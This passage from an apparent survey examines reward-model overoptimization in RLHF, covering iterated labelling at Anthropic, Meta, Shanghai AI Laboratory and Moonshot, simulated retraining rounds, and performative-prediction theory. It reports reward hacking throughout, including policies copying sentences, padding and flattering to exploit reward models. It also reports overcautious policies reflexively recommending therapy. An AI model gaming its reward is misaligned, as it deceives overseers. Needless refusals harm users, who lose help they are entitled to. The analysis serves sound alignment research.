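The first row is weak evidence for missing coverage. Both models had the same number of labels, and the researchers often found inaccuracies in the offline model's summaries, but the 64–36 result comes from a single pair of runs. (The paper's introduction puts the preference on Reddit posts at 71 percent.) The next two rows show how noisy such comparisons are. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels lost 60–40 to the one with 30,000, and on news articles it narrowly lost to the one with 15,000. An automatic measure of overlap with human summaries also favoured the online model on news articles, though Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be largely noise.

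The online and offline models may also have been at different KL distances from the starting policy, and so at different points on the overoptimization curve. The summarization runs used a fixed KL penalty, and the researchers had noticed that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances. They adjusted the penalty to hit a target distance for the style tasks, but not for summarization.

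To track progress, labellers also regularly compared two samples from the current policy with two from the starting policy, and the researchers added these labels to the online training data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that comparisons with a separate reference policy were important for repairing rewards, so the benefit of the online data may have come partly from comparing the two policies.

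The last two rows of the table show a problem that fresh labels did not fix. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles, while skipping greetings and other preamble.

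Copying helped accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 6 from each dataset for the original GPT-2. The model that had first learned from human summaries copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. The labellers may therefore have been right to prefer the copying model to that one. Their preference for copied sentences over human-written summaries is harder to defend. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

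The labellers had plenty of chances to mark copying down, because the reward model was retrained 19 times on current samples, but they kept rewarding it. This result is expected if there is a shared blind spot, but not if the problem is missing coverage, because the reward model's training data included copied summaries throughout.

Collecting labels online also made careless labelling harder to catch. Scale AI, the company that managed the labellers, mixed in benchmark questions with agreed answers and removed people who did badly on them. The benchmark questions used samples from the starting policy, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches and freezing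 the reward model between batches would work better.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a loop of this kind at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. The comparisons about helpfulness came in three sets:

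- **Base:** 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting policy.
- **Best-of-k:** 52,000 comparisons from a system that usually drew 16 replies from the starting policy and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest.
- **Online:** 22,000 comparisons involving policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

At each update, the team pooled the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so the team gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

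Bai and colleagues wanted fresh labels because the reward model became less reliable at high scores. Overall it was well calibrated, meaning that its score differences matched how often crowdworkers preferred one reply to the other. But when both replies scored highly, it agreed with crowdworkers less often. The paper gives three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. More labels on good replies directly address only the second. The final reward model, trained on all three sets, agreed with crowdworkers on 74 percent of held-out base comparisons, 70 percent of best-of-k comparisons and 67 percent of online ones. Even a perfect reward model would predict choices between close pairs less accurately, so the lower agreement on newer replies isn't necessarily a fault in this one.

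#### Two reward models from the same data

To look for exploitation without collecting more labels, Bai and colleagues split the base and best-of-k data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one model and used the other only to score its outputs. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

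The gap between the two models' scores captures only errors they don't share. Both were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers and replies from the same mixture of policies. If both overrated long replies, for example, their scores would rise together while quality fell. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means overoptimization may have begun well before the scores diverged. The divergence does show that chance differences between the two sets of labels were enough to produce different errors at high scores. Scarce data at high scores would have that effect, even with no change in who labels or how.

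#### What remained after five weeks

Crowdworkers also compared versions of the final online policy from different stages of its training. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. So after five weeks of fresh labels, the reward model still overrated the policy trained against it.

A good part of this discrepancy came from the conversations before the replies. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, the policies being compared wrote every reply, which led to different conversations. When Bai and colleagues scored those conversations, the reward model's predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' preferences, though a gap remained. Distribution shift can therefore come from the prompts as well as the answers, and a team that collects fresh labels only on new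 answers to old prompts would miss the shift in prompts.

The remaining gap has several possible explanations. The last policy in any loop trains against a reward model that has no labels on that policy's own outputs, so some error is likely even if missing coverage is the only problem. Bai and colleagues report this breakdown only for the final models, so we can't tell whether the gap was shrinking over the five weeks.

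#### Equal numbers of labels

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones trained without online data. But the online policies also benefited from about 20 percent more comparisons, better training settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

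This is the best evidence in any of these production pipelines that it matters which outputs people label. It rules out the number of labels and the training settings as explanations. The mixed dataset still differed from the base dataset in other ways:

- The crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved. The base comparisons came from the earliest model, so the mixed dataset may simply have had better labels.
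- Each policy trained partly on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the two policies practised on different conversations.
- A third of the mixed data came from best-of-k sampling. Choosing the best of 16 replies moves the output distribution less than 2.8 nats (the logarithm of 16) from the starting policy, so these replies were high-scoring but not far from where the policy began.

The last difference affects what "coverage" means. If the best-of-k comparisons accounted for most of the improvement, the useful labels were on rare good replies that the starting policy could already produce, and the team could have collected them without reinforcement learning. A third arm with only base and best-of-k data would have separated their effect from that of the optimized policy's samples. The result supports labelling the outputs that optimization favours, but doesn't show that they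 have to come from an optimized policy.

#### Too many referrals to therapy

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their scores had reached the upper end of the range in the labelled data on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, but not on ordinary requests for help.

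Bai and colleagues doubted that labelling more of these replies would solve the problem, although it looks like one of missing coverage. For this part of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful of two replies, so the conversations got steadily worse. The reward model could learn from these labels what to avoid, but little about what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. And if a flat refusal is the least harmful reply, a reward model trained on correct labels would still reward it. The team eased the problem by including more ordinary requests in policy training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future. The online dataset contained no comparisons of this type, so the weekly updates did not test whether fresh labels would help.

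### Llama 2 and a check that found no divergence

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta scaled up the loop, collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two model variants, and marked how much better their choice was.

Meta's researchers say they refreshed the data because distribution shift can quickly reduce a reward model's accuracy. Before each new round of tuning, they collected comparisons using the latest chat models. They cite earlier work for the claim about distribution shift and do not show how an old reward model performed on newer replies. Reward-model accuracy kept rising as the weekly batches accumulated, but each batch made the dataset both larger and more recent, so this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

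Accuracy is also hard to compare across rounds. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81 percent of comparisons where they rated one reply significantly better, but on only 55 percent where they saw almost no difference. If better chat models produce more near-ties, accuracy would fall from round to round even if the reward model had not become worse.

To check for overoptimization, Meta's researchers scored their models with a second, more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no divergence from human preferences and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped to prevent it. That is plausible, but *Llama 2* doesn't test it, because it has no run against a frozen reward model to show whether divergence would have appeared without the updates. The second reward model also wasn't fully independent, since Meta kept public preference data in the training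 mix for its own reward models, so they could easily have shared some errors.

Other safeguards could also explain the result. Meta kept a KL penalty, ran only 200 to 400 iterations of PPO and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Up to RLHF-V4, the researchers used only rejection sampling, in which they drew several replies to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. They then added PPO on top, so later versions differ from early ones in their training algorithm as well as in having a newer reward model.

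By the scores of Meta's own reward models, its chat models had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. Meta also used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, and the final model still won more than 60 percent of the time, but by a smaller margin. The researchers had expected the smaller margin, since a reward model trained on Llama 2's replies may favour them. This bias inflates the score without any overoptimization, so it should not count as evidence of overoptimization unless the bias grows during training.

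#### The lost rhymes

RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The researchers had fine-tuned it only on the best replies from RLHF-V2, and suspected it had forgotten some of what earlier versions could do. In later rounds they added top-scoring replies from all previous versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

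The data in question trained the policy. The reward model had kept its old comparisons all along, so this case doesn't support pooling labels across rounds, though it is sometimes used to argue for it. Someone who saw only that the third model rhymed badly might blame the new reward model for undervaluing rhyme. They could check this by having the reward model score rhyming and non-rhyming poems. If it still preferred the rhyming ones, the fault would lie in the policy's training data.

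### Patching exploits in InternLM2

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop that deals directly with exploits. The developers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner institutions, first trained a reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. They then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning and updated the reward model in two ways.

The "fast path" handles exploits that the developers have noticed. After each round, they look for ways the policy has gained reward without giving better answers. For each pattern, they build preference pairs from the policy's replies early and late in that round, to teach the reward model to score the exploit lower. According to Cai and colleagues, adding 20 to 100 such pairs is enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding that pattern.

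The "slow path" is meant for broader improvement. Professional annotators compare replies from the starting policy and from early and late stages of reinforcement learning. This takes time, so each new reward model is trained on whatever labels are ready, which may not include any for replies from the current round's policy. The fast path partly makes up for the delay, but only for exploits that someone has spotted.

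A patch of a hundred pairs is about 1/24,000 the size of the original dataset, so the extra volume can't explain the repair. The result also counts against a strong form of misspecification for these exploits, because a reward model that was unable to represent the difference could not have learned it from 100 examples. Missing coverage fits the result well. But the developers chose the pairs to isolate one fault they already understood, and a random sample of policy outputs would probably need far more labels to fix it. They also don't report whether a patch made the reward model worse elsewhere. For example, a reward model that learns from 50 pairs to score bulleted lists lower could start marking down useful ones.

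It is much less clear whether exploits ended or were only replaced by new ones. Cai and colleagues say that they ran several rounds to counter the reward hacking that emerged in each phase, and that later PPO training tends to expose more reward hacking. Both remarks suggest that new exploits kept appearing. They collected thousands of pairs in the fast path, including both patches and other online preference data. If most of these pairs were patches, and each exploit took 20 to 100 pairs to patch, the team must have dealt with at least twenty or so exploits over three rounds. They don't list the exploits or give a number for each round.

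If the team found fewer exploits each round, that would be evidence that missing coverage causes overoptimization, while a steady number would be evidence for adversarial dynamics. But the number would also depend on how hard the team looked. It would rise as developers got better at recognizing exploits with practice, and fall if the policy's faults were too subtle for them to notice.

Cai and colleagues report that PPO training was stable and partly credit the online updates. But they also limited reward scores to between −5 and 5, used a KL penalty, and released the checkpoints that did best on validation data. They don't describe a comparison run in which the policy trained for three rounds against the original reward model. The fast path shows that developers can repair a known exploit with little effort, but not how many unknown exploits remained when training stopped after the third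 round.

### Judges that change during training

More recent pipelines often replace the single-number reward model with a language model that judges answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Moonshot AI used this approach for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers using several rubrics, including some that Moonshot wrote to prevent reward hacking.

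Moonshot also kept updating this judge, or critic, on the current policy's outputs for tasks with checkable answers, where an automatic test can supply the label. The developers hoped that these updates would also improve the critic's judgements of essays and advice, and that its standards would adjust as the policy changed.

Moonshot's refresh differs from Anthropic's and Meta's because the critic is updated on fresh outputs mostly from mathematics, code and similar tasks. Suppose the policy learns to write essays in a confident tone because the critic scores that tone highly. Correct labels on code might make the critic more accurate in general, or they might not affect this weakness, because unit tests don't measure tone. The critic gets no fresh labels on the open-ended outputs it has to judge, so the loop tests transfer between tasks more than it tests whether missing coverage causes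 overoptimization. Moonshot reports broad improvements from the complete recipe but doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic.

Its successor relies more heavily on judge models. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot used them for coding, search and other agent tasks as well as chat, in addition to rewards that software can verify. To limit reward hacking, the developers used several rubrics suited to different tasks. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit a flaw in any one rubric, and it doesn't require fresh labels. If a later model exploited its judge less, that would therefore not be evidence that refreshing the judge had worked, since the rubrics could also explain it.

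*AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that refreshes the rubric itself. A language model checks individual outputs from the current policy for signs of reward hacking, such as stuffing an answer with words from the rubric, flattering the user or padding for length. It then decides whether the rubric needs a "patch" to close a loophole or an "upgrade" to set a higher standard.

Most human labelling loops make both changes at once, and the distinction would be useful there too. A reward model can stop being helpful because the policy has learned to exploit it, or because nearly all the policy's answers now score well and the remaining differences are too small to guide training. Fresh labels on better answers can help in either case, so an improvement after a refresh may come partly from finer distinctions among good answers rather than from fixing an exploit. Bai and colleagues' online data could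 have helped in this way, since crowdworkers were comparing better replies than those in the base set.

Automatic updates are fast enough to run throughout training, which human labelling rarely is. But they depend on the language model detecting the exploit. If it overrates flattery in the same way as the judge it is correcting, it will leave the rubric unchanged.

### Why production reports rarely isolate the cause

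Cost is the usual explanation. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes iterated RLHF as effective but expensive and slow. A proper control requires another set of labels on samples from the starting policy, another policy to train, and more human evaluation. If single runs vary as much as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, everything also has to be repeated several times.

Cost doesn't explain everything, though. Bai and colleagues made their controlled comparison with labels they already had, by building two datasets of equal size from different periods. Any developer that keeps its old batches could do the same. Meta could have used its weekly batches for a more detailed version, training one reward model on 100,000 early comparisons and another on 100,000 late ones. A run against a frozen reward model would cost even less because it needs only computing time and a final evaluation,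 with no new training labels, but neither Meta nor the InternLM2 team reports one.

The larger obstacle is that developers are trying to release a good model. A team that finds better training settings in the third week will use them immediately, even though this spoils the comparison with the second week. Nor will it ask annotators who have become more skilled to label as they did before. Leaving a known exploit in place for an extra round might reveal whether it grows or fades, but the team has strong reason to patch it immediately.

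Developers also stop training when held-out results get worse, choose the best checkpoint and penalize distance from the starting policy, so the published model may never show the drop in quality that researchers want to explain. To measure overoptimization, researchers have to train past the point where quality starts to fall, with both refreshed and frozen reward models, and then pay people to rate the bad answers that result.

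## Four simulated rounds with a known true reward

A simulated labeller makes such runs practical. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and they let each round continue long after quality could start to fall. Each four-round run took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. The researchers could therefore compare many versions of the loop and repeat most of them with eight random seeds.

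The researchers used small models, a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, with separate sets for fine-tuning the starting policy, labelling, reinforcement learning and evaluation. In each round, the gold model picked the better of two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. The instructions were not part of longer conversations, so the shift in conversations that complicated Anthropic's results could not occur.

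They varied which rounds' labels the reward model trained on, which rounds' reward models the policy trained against, and which policy each round started from. When they compared ways of using the labels, they always optimized the policy against the newest reward model and started each round from the initial policy.

### Old labels, new labels or both

The first reward model was trained on 1,000 labels, all for samples from the starting policy. Under training against this model, the gold score eventually collapsed, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the starting policy. Answers had at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so at 200 nats the optimized policy gave a typical token in its answers more than twice the probability that the starting policy did.

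After four rounds the collapse was gone, whichever labels the reward model used.

| Training data | Comparisons | Source of the answers | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | Starting policy | Falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Round four, latest batch only | 1,000 | Optimized policy from round three | Stays positive |
| Round four, fixed-size sample from all batches | 1,000 | Starting policy and three optimized policies | Stays positive, slightly higher |
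| Round four, all batches pooled | 4,000 | Starting policy and three optimized policies | Stays positive, highest between 50 and 200 nats |

Wolf and colleagues present these as competing ways to manage data, but the version that used only the latest batch also controls for dataset size, because its fourth reward model trained on exactly as many comparisons as the first. The policies trained against those two reward models began from the same starting policy and trained for the same number of steps. The researchers plotted gold scores against KL distance from that starting policy, so the two can be compared at equal distances. The main difference was which policy's answers the gold model had labelled. Extra data, a reset or a moving KL reference therefore can't explain why one policy collapsed and the other didn't. Round one already supplies 1,000 labels on starting-policy samples, with several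 seeds, so the comparison doesn't need another set.

This result is stronger evidence than Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets that the source of the labelled answers matters, because the gold model labelled by the same standard in every round, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had changed between batches.

The latest-batch version also passes a test much like the fresh-policy test that McKinney and colleagues used on HalfCheetah. Its reward model had no labels on samples from the starting policy, yet a policy trained with it from that starting point did better than one trained with the first reward model. The starting policy was already fairly competent, which may be why the HalfCheetah problem didn't appear here.

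The fixed-size sample gives some evidence about misspecification. If a small reward model could fit only one region of outputs at a time, replacing most of the latest labels with older ones should have made it worse on the outputs the policy was moving toward. Instead, the replacement helped slightly. This is evidence against severe competition between old and new labels, though milder misspecification could easily remain.

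The pooled version also did clearly better than the fixed-size sample, which came from the same mixture of policies but contained a quarter as many comparisons. The order of the versions was already visible in round two. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to dataset size, in line with an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues also checked whether repeated instructions were hurting the fixed-size sample. Drawing each instruction exactly once helped a little between 100 and 250 nats, but not enough to explain the gap.

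A developer who pools labels therefore benefits from both more labels and fresh samples, so the difference between round one and the pooled fourth round overstates what fresh samples contribute. The latest-batch version shows that new samples help when the number of labels is fixed. To test whether more labels alone would also have prevented the collapse, the experiment would need a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of starting-policy samples.

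### Progress that slows after three rounds

In the pooled version, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL distance. The improvements shrank as the gap did and had largely levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every version.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that completely eliminating overoptimization is unattainable. Their experiment shows only that the gap did not close in four rounds of 1,000 labels with reward models this small. Later papers tend to cite the result for the part that remained. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, mention it as evidence that failures of this kind persist under iterated RLHF. The reduction is at least as important for understanding the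 cause, since a large part of the problem went away when the reward model had labels on the right outputs.

Missing coverage and misspecification would both produce the plateau, so it doesn't favour either explanation. Pooling the batches adds to the slowdown, because the second batch doubles the dataset while the fourth enlarges it by only a third.

### Using several rounds' reward models

Instead of retraining on an ever-larger dataset, a team could keep the reward models from earlier rounds and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, optimizing against a pessimistic combination of the scores, and averaging the models' weights into a single model.

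With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these ways of combining models did much better than using the newest model alone, and training one model on the pooled labels still did best. The combined models had also trained on all the batches between them, so the labels help more when one model learns from all of them together. One likely reason is that averaging keeps part of the old models' mistakes. If the first reward model overrates 800-word answers by four points and the other three score them correctly, the average still overrates them by one. Scoring every answer with several models also takes more memory and time.

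All the designs improved with larger reward models of 160 million parameters. The average and the pessimistic combination improved most, coming close to the pooled version by round four.

Repeating the loop with a larger reward model also tests for misspecification, which predicts that the remaining gap should shrink. The larger model did better here, but its greater capacity may not be the reason. A larger pretrained model can represent more, but it usually also learns more from 1,000 labels and guesses better about outputs it has no labels for. Gao and colleagues saw larger reward models hold up better without any retraining. The improvement is therefore compatible with missing coverage, and attributing it to capacity would require a run in which extra labels had stopped helping.

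### Why overoptimized policies did not recover

Success depended most on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the initial policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. Those runs overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold score did not get above zero in rounds three and four.

The reward model's training data is an unlikely cause of this, because results improved with every round when the researchers built datasets the same way, by sampling from all batches, but reset the policy each time. The reward models in the two versions were not identical, though, since the policies had diverged and produced different answers to label. A more direct test would be to train the original starting policy against a late reward model from the failed runs. If the starting policy did well, the failure would be due entirely to the damaged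 policy.

Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers become less varied during prolonged optimization. Reinforcement learning makes some of the answers a policy already produces more likely than others. If nearly all of those answers share a fault, there are few better ones to reinforce.

A formula that Wang and colleagues use to forecast the effect of editing a reward model shows how severe this can be. Let $f$ be some feature of an answer and $\Delta r$ the difference between the new reward model's score and the old one's. Early in training, the change in how often the feature appears is roughly

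$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa \,\operatorname{Cov}(f, \Delta r),$$

where $\kappa$ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, and the covariance is taken over the policy's current answers to the same prompt. Suppose the new reward model lowers the score of every padded answer by $c$ points. If a share $p$ of the answers are padded, the covariance is $-c\,p(1-p)$. With half the answers padded, that is $-0.25c$. With 99.9 percent padded, it is about $-0.001c$, so the same correction initially works 250 times more slowly. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, forecasts based on this covariance explained 82 percent of the standardized change in the features that Wang and colleagues tracked over 200 steps.

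Low variety also makes the next batch of labels less useful. If both answers to an instruction are padded, the labeller has little to choose between, and the label doesn't show that a concise answer would have been better than either.

Each round can instead start from a blend of the weights of the last round's initial and final policies. This worked better than continuing directly from the final policy. These runs improved steadily on average, though the most badly overoptimized seeds did not recover. Blending benefited substantially from the larger reward model, and the researchers suspect that with more rounds it might match or beat a full reset. The drawback of a reset is that each policy has to make all its progress again within one round.

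These failures could be consistent with the formula in which Gao and colleagues split one long optimization run into $k$ rounds, each continuing from the last. By that formula, a round longer than $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ makes the policy worse, so if every round runs that far, adding rounds adds losses. The continued runs therefore provide little evidence about a loop that stops each round near its peak and retrains there. Wolf and colleagues emphasize early stopping when the policy isn't reset.

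### Errors that average scores hide

Most studies compare the average scores of a reward model and the gold model. These averages can agree even when the reward model is badly wrong about a few answers. Suppose it scores five answers in a hundred four points too high and the other 95 about 0.2 points too low. Its average is right, but the policy will move towards the five overrated answers.

To catch such cases, Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of scores using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistical measure of how much two sets of samples differ. They first rescaled each model's scores to mean zero and variance one, because shifting or stretching a reward doesn't change which policies it ranks higher. Then, for gold scores $a, a'$ and reward-model scores $b, b'$,

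$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 when two scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. If the two distributions match, scores are as similar across the two sets as within them, so the MMD is zero.

In the pooled version, the MMD was low once the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data. It rose again at high KL in all four rounds, fastest in the first. The two models' averages were close by the later rounds, so a study that reported only averages would have missed part of the remaining error.

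This pattern fits missing coverage well, because the newest labels cover only the kinds of outputs the previous policy produced, and the next policy can produce different ones. It also resembles what adversarial dynamics predicts, which is that the gap reopens during every optimization. The slower rise after round one favours missing coverage, but four rounds are too few to tell whether the rise would eventually disappear or settle at a constant rate.

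The MMD compares how often each score occurs and ignores which answer received it, so a low value is only weak evidence that the reward model agrees with the gold model. If the gold model gave very high scores to five excellent answers, and the reward model gave the same scores to five terrible ones, the MMD would be zero. In the final round, the version trained only on the latest batch had a consistently low MMD, although pooling produced better policies.

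### When retraining settles down

The loop might in principle reach a point where retraining no longer changes the reward model. Wolf and colleagues connect this possibility to performative prediction, a theory of predictive models that change the data they are later tested on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

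A reward model affects its own data through the policy. Write $\phi$ for its parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the distribution of labelled comparisons that results from optimizing a policy against it, and $\ell$ for its training loss. A round that uses only the latest batch, with unlimited labels, is then

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

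A reward model $\phi^*$ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about itself:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

Optimizing a policy against $\phi^*$, labelling its samples and retraining would return $\phi^*$ again.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under these conditions:

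- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters or the data do.
- **Strong convexity.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upward by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, like a bowl with one lowest point.
- **Limited sensitivity.** A small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Formally, the earth mover's distance between $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\phi')$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $\phi$ and $\phi'$, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/L$.

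Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If that ratio is one half, four rounds reduce the distance to at most a sixteenth of its initial value. If any condition fails, retraining can keep changing the model forever.

Wolf and colleagues argue that PPO breaks the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. Suppose the starting policy writes long and short answers equally often, and the KL penalty is weak, with $\tau = 0.02$. A reward model that scores long answers 0.1 points higher predicts that labellers prefer them 52.5 percent of the time, but the optimal policy against it writes long answers 99 percent of the time. If the reward model changes slightly, so that short answers score 0.1 points higher instead, the optimal policy writes long answers less than 1 percent of the time.

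A KL penalty keeps the sensitivity finite, but the sensitivity can easily still be too large for the theorem. At the exact optimum, the policy's response to a change in reward is proportional to $1/\tau$, so halving the penalty doubles the response. Real training stops short of this optimum. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty, the response levelled off at about half of what $1/\tau$ implies, and early in training it didn't depend on the penalty at all. Shorter rounds and stronger penalties should both make the loop steadier, but they also reduce the optimization in each round.

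Like PPO, the reward models are an obstacle to applying the theory, because they are neural networks, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity does not hold globally for large ones. The theory also requires that deploying a given reward model always produces the same data. Resetting the policy each round roughly satisfies this requirement, but if the policy continues from the previous round, its samples depend on all earlier reward models too.

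#### Pooling as a stabilizer

The theorem describes retraining on the latest data, which wasn't the best version in the experiment. More recent theory gives better support for pooling. In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on only the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. If it instead predicts the average of all past outcomes, starting from 1, its next predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and they approach one half.

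Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general version. If a learner retrains on its entire history and then picks at random among the models from all $T$ rounds, this mixture comes within

$$\frac{G^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log T + 1}{T}$$

of stability, where $G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients. The result holds for any response of the data to the model, however abrupt, so PPO's sensitivity doesn't matter. The loss still has to be strongly convex. The guarantee is also slow to take effect: after four rounds, the bound is still 60 percent of its value after one.

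It also doesn't describe what developers do. The mixture includes the first reward model, which led to collapse in this experiment, while a developer would use only the last one. Farina and Perdomo therefore give a reason to expect pooling to reduce swings between rounds, but their theorem doesn't explain the gold scores. The extra labels are a simpler explanation for those.

#### Stable reward models can still be wrong

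Wolf and colleagues suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimized, since it would perform optimally on the outputs it leads to. But it would be optimal only among reward models of the same form. A network too small to represent the true reward may reach a stable point and still score the policy's answers wrongly, and further retraining would not correct the errors.

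Stability also doesn't guarantee low error compared with other models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to a unique stable model, and that model has the highest prediction error of all once each model is tested on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable models are close to the best available one when the data respond only weakly to the model, which is the condition that a weak KL penalty undermines. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, 

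reports a related result for models that predict probabilities: their predictions can match the resulting data perfectly and still score arbitrarily badly.

A low prediction error in the reward model would be little evidence that the policy's answers were good. If the policy gave nearly the same poor answer every time, the reward model would face few difficult comparisons and could be both accurate and stable. Similarly, a plateau in the gold score doesn't show that the loop has stabilized, because successive reward models might be replacing one error with another that lowers the gold score by the same amount. Scoring one fixed set of answers with each reward model would show whether the models were still changing.

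### What the simulation leaves out

In this simulation, the reward model and the labeller can't both miss the same flaw in an answer, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. With human labellers, the same four rounds could bring the reward model into agreement with the labels while the answers got worse.

Misspecification, on the other hand, is almost certainly present from the start. The gold model has 100 times as many parameters as the smaller reward models and 44 times as many as the larger ones, so the reward models probably can't reproduce its judgements everywhere, however many labels they get. The overoptimization left after four rounds could come from this limit or from having only 4,000 labels. Training a reward model as large as the gold model on the same pooled data would help separate these possibilities. That model could represent the true reward, so any remaining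 error would have to come from the data or the training.

The scores also don't show which exploits the policy used. The gap could shrink over four rounds because one exploit fades, or because the policy uses a series of different exploits, each less damaging than the last. To tell these apart, researchers would have to read the answers from each round, or track features such as length and formatting, and then check whether the third reward model still penalized what the second had learned to penalize.

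## Retraining the reward model without new labels

In the simulated rounds, fresh labels moved the reward model's training data towards the current policy's outputs and also supplied judgements the labeller had not made. A team can get the first effect alone by keeping the old labels and giving more weight to those on answers the current policy is likely to generate. If distribution shift causes overoptimization, this reweighting should help even though it adds no information. Ackermann and colleagues built their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), on this idea.

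### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

Let $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ be the expected Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ when both answers come from policy $\pi$. With unlimited labels on starting-policy samples, training finds the parameters $\theta_{\text{init}}$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}$. But the current policy $\pi$ learns from scores on its own outputs, where the best parameters are the $\theta_\pi$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}_\pi$. By definition,

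$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_{\text{init}}) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

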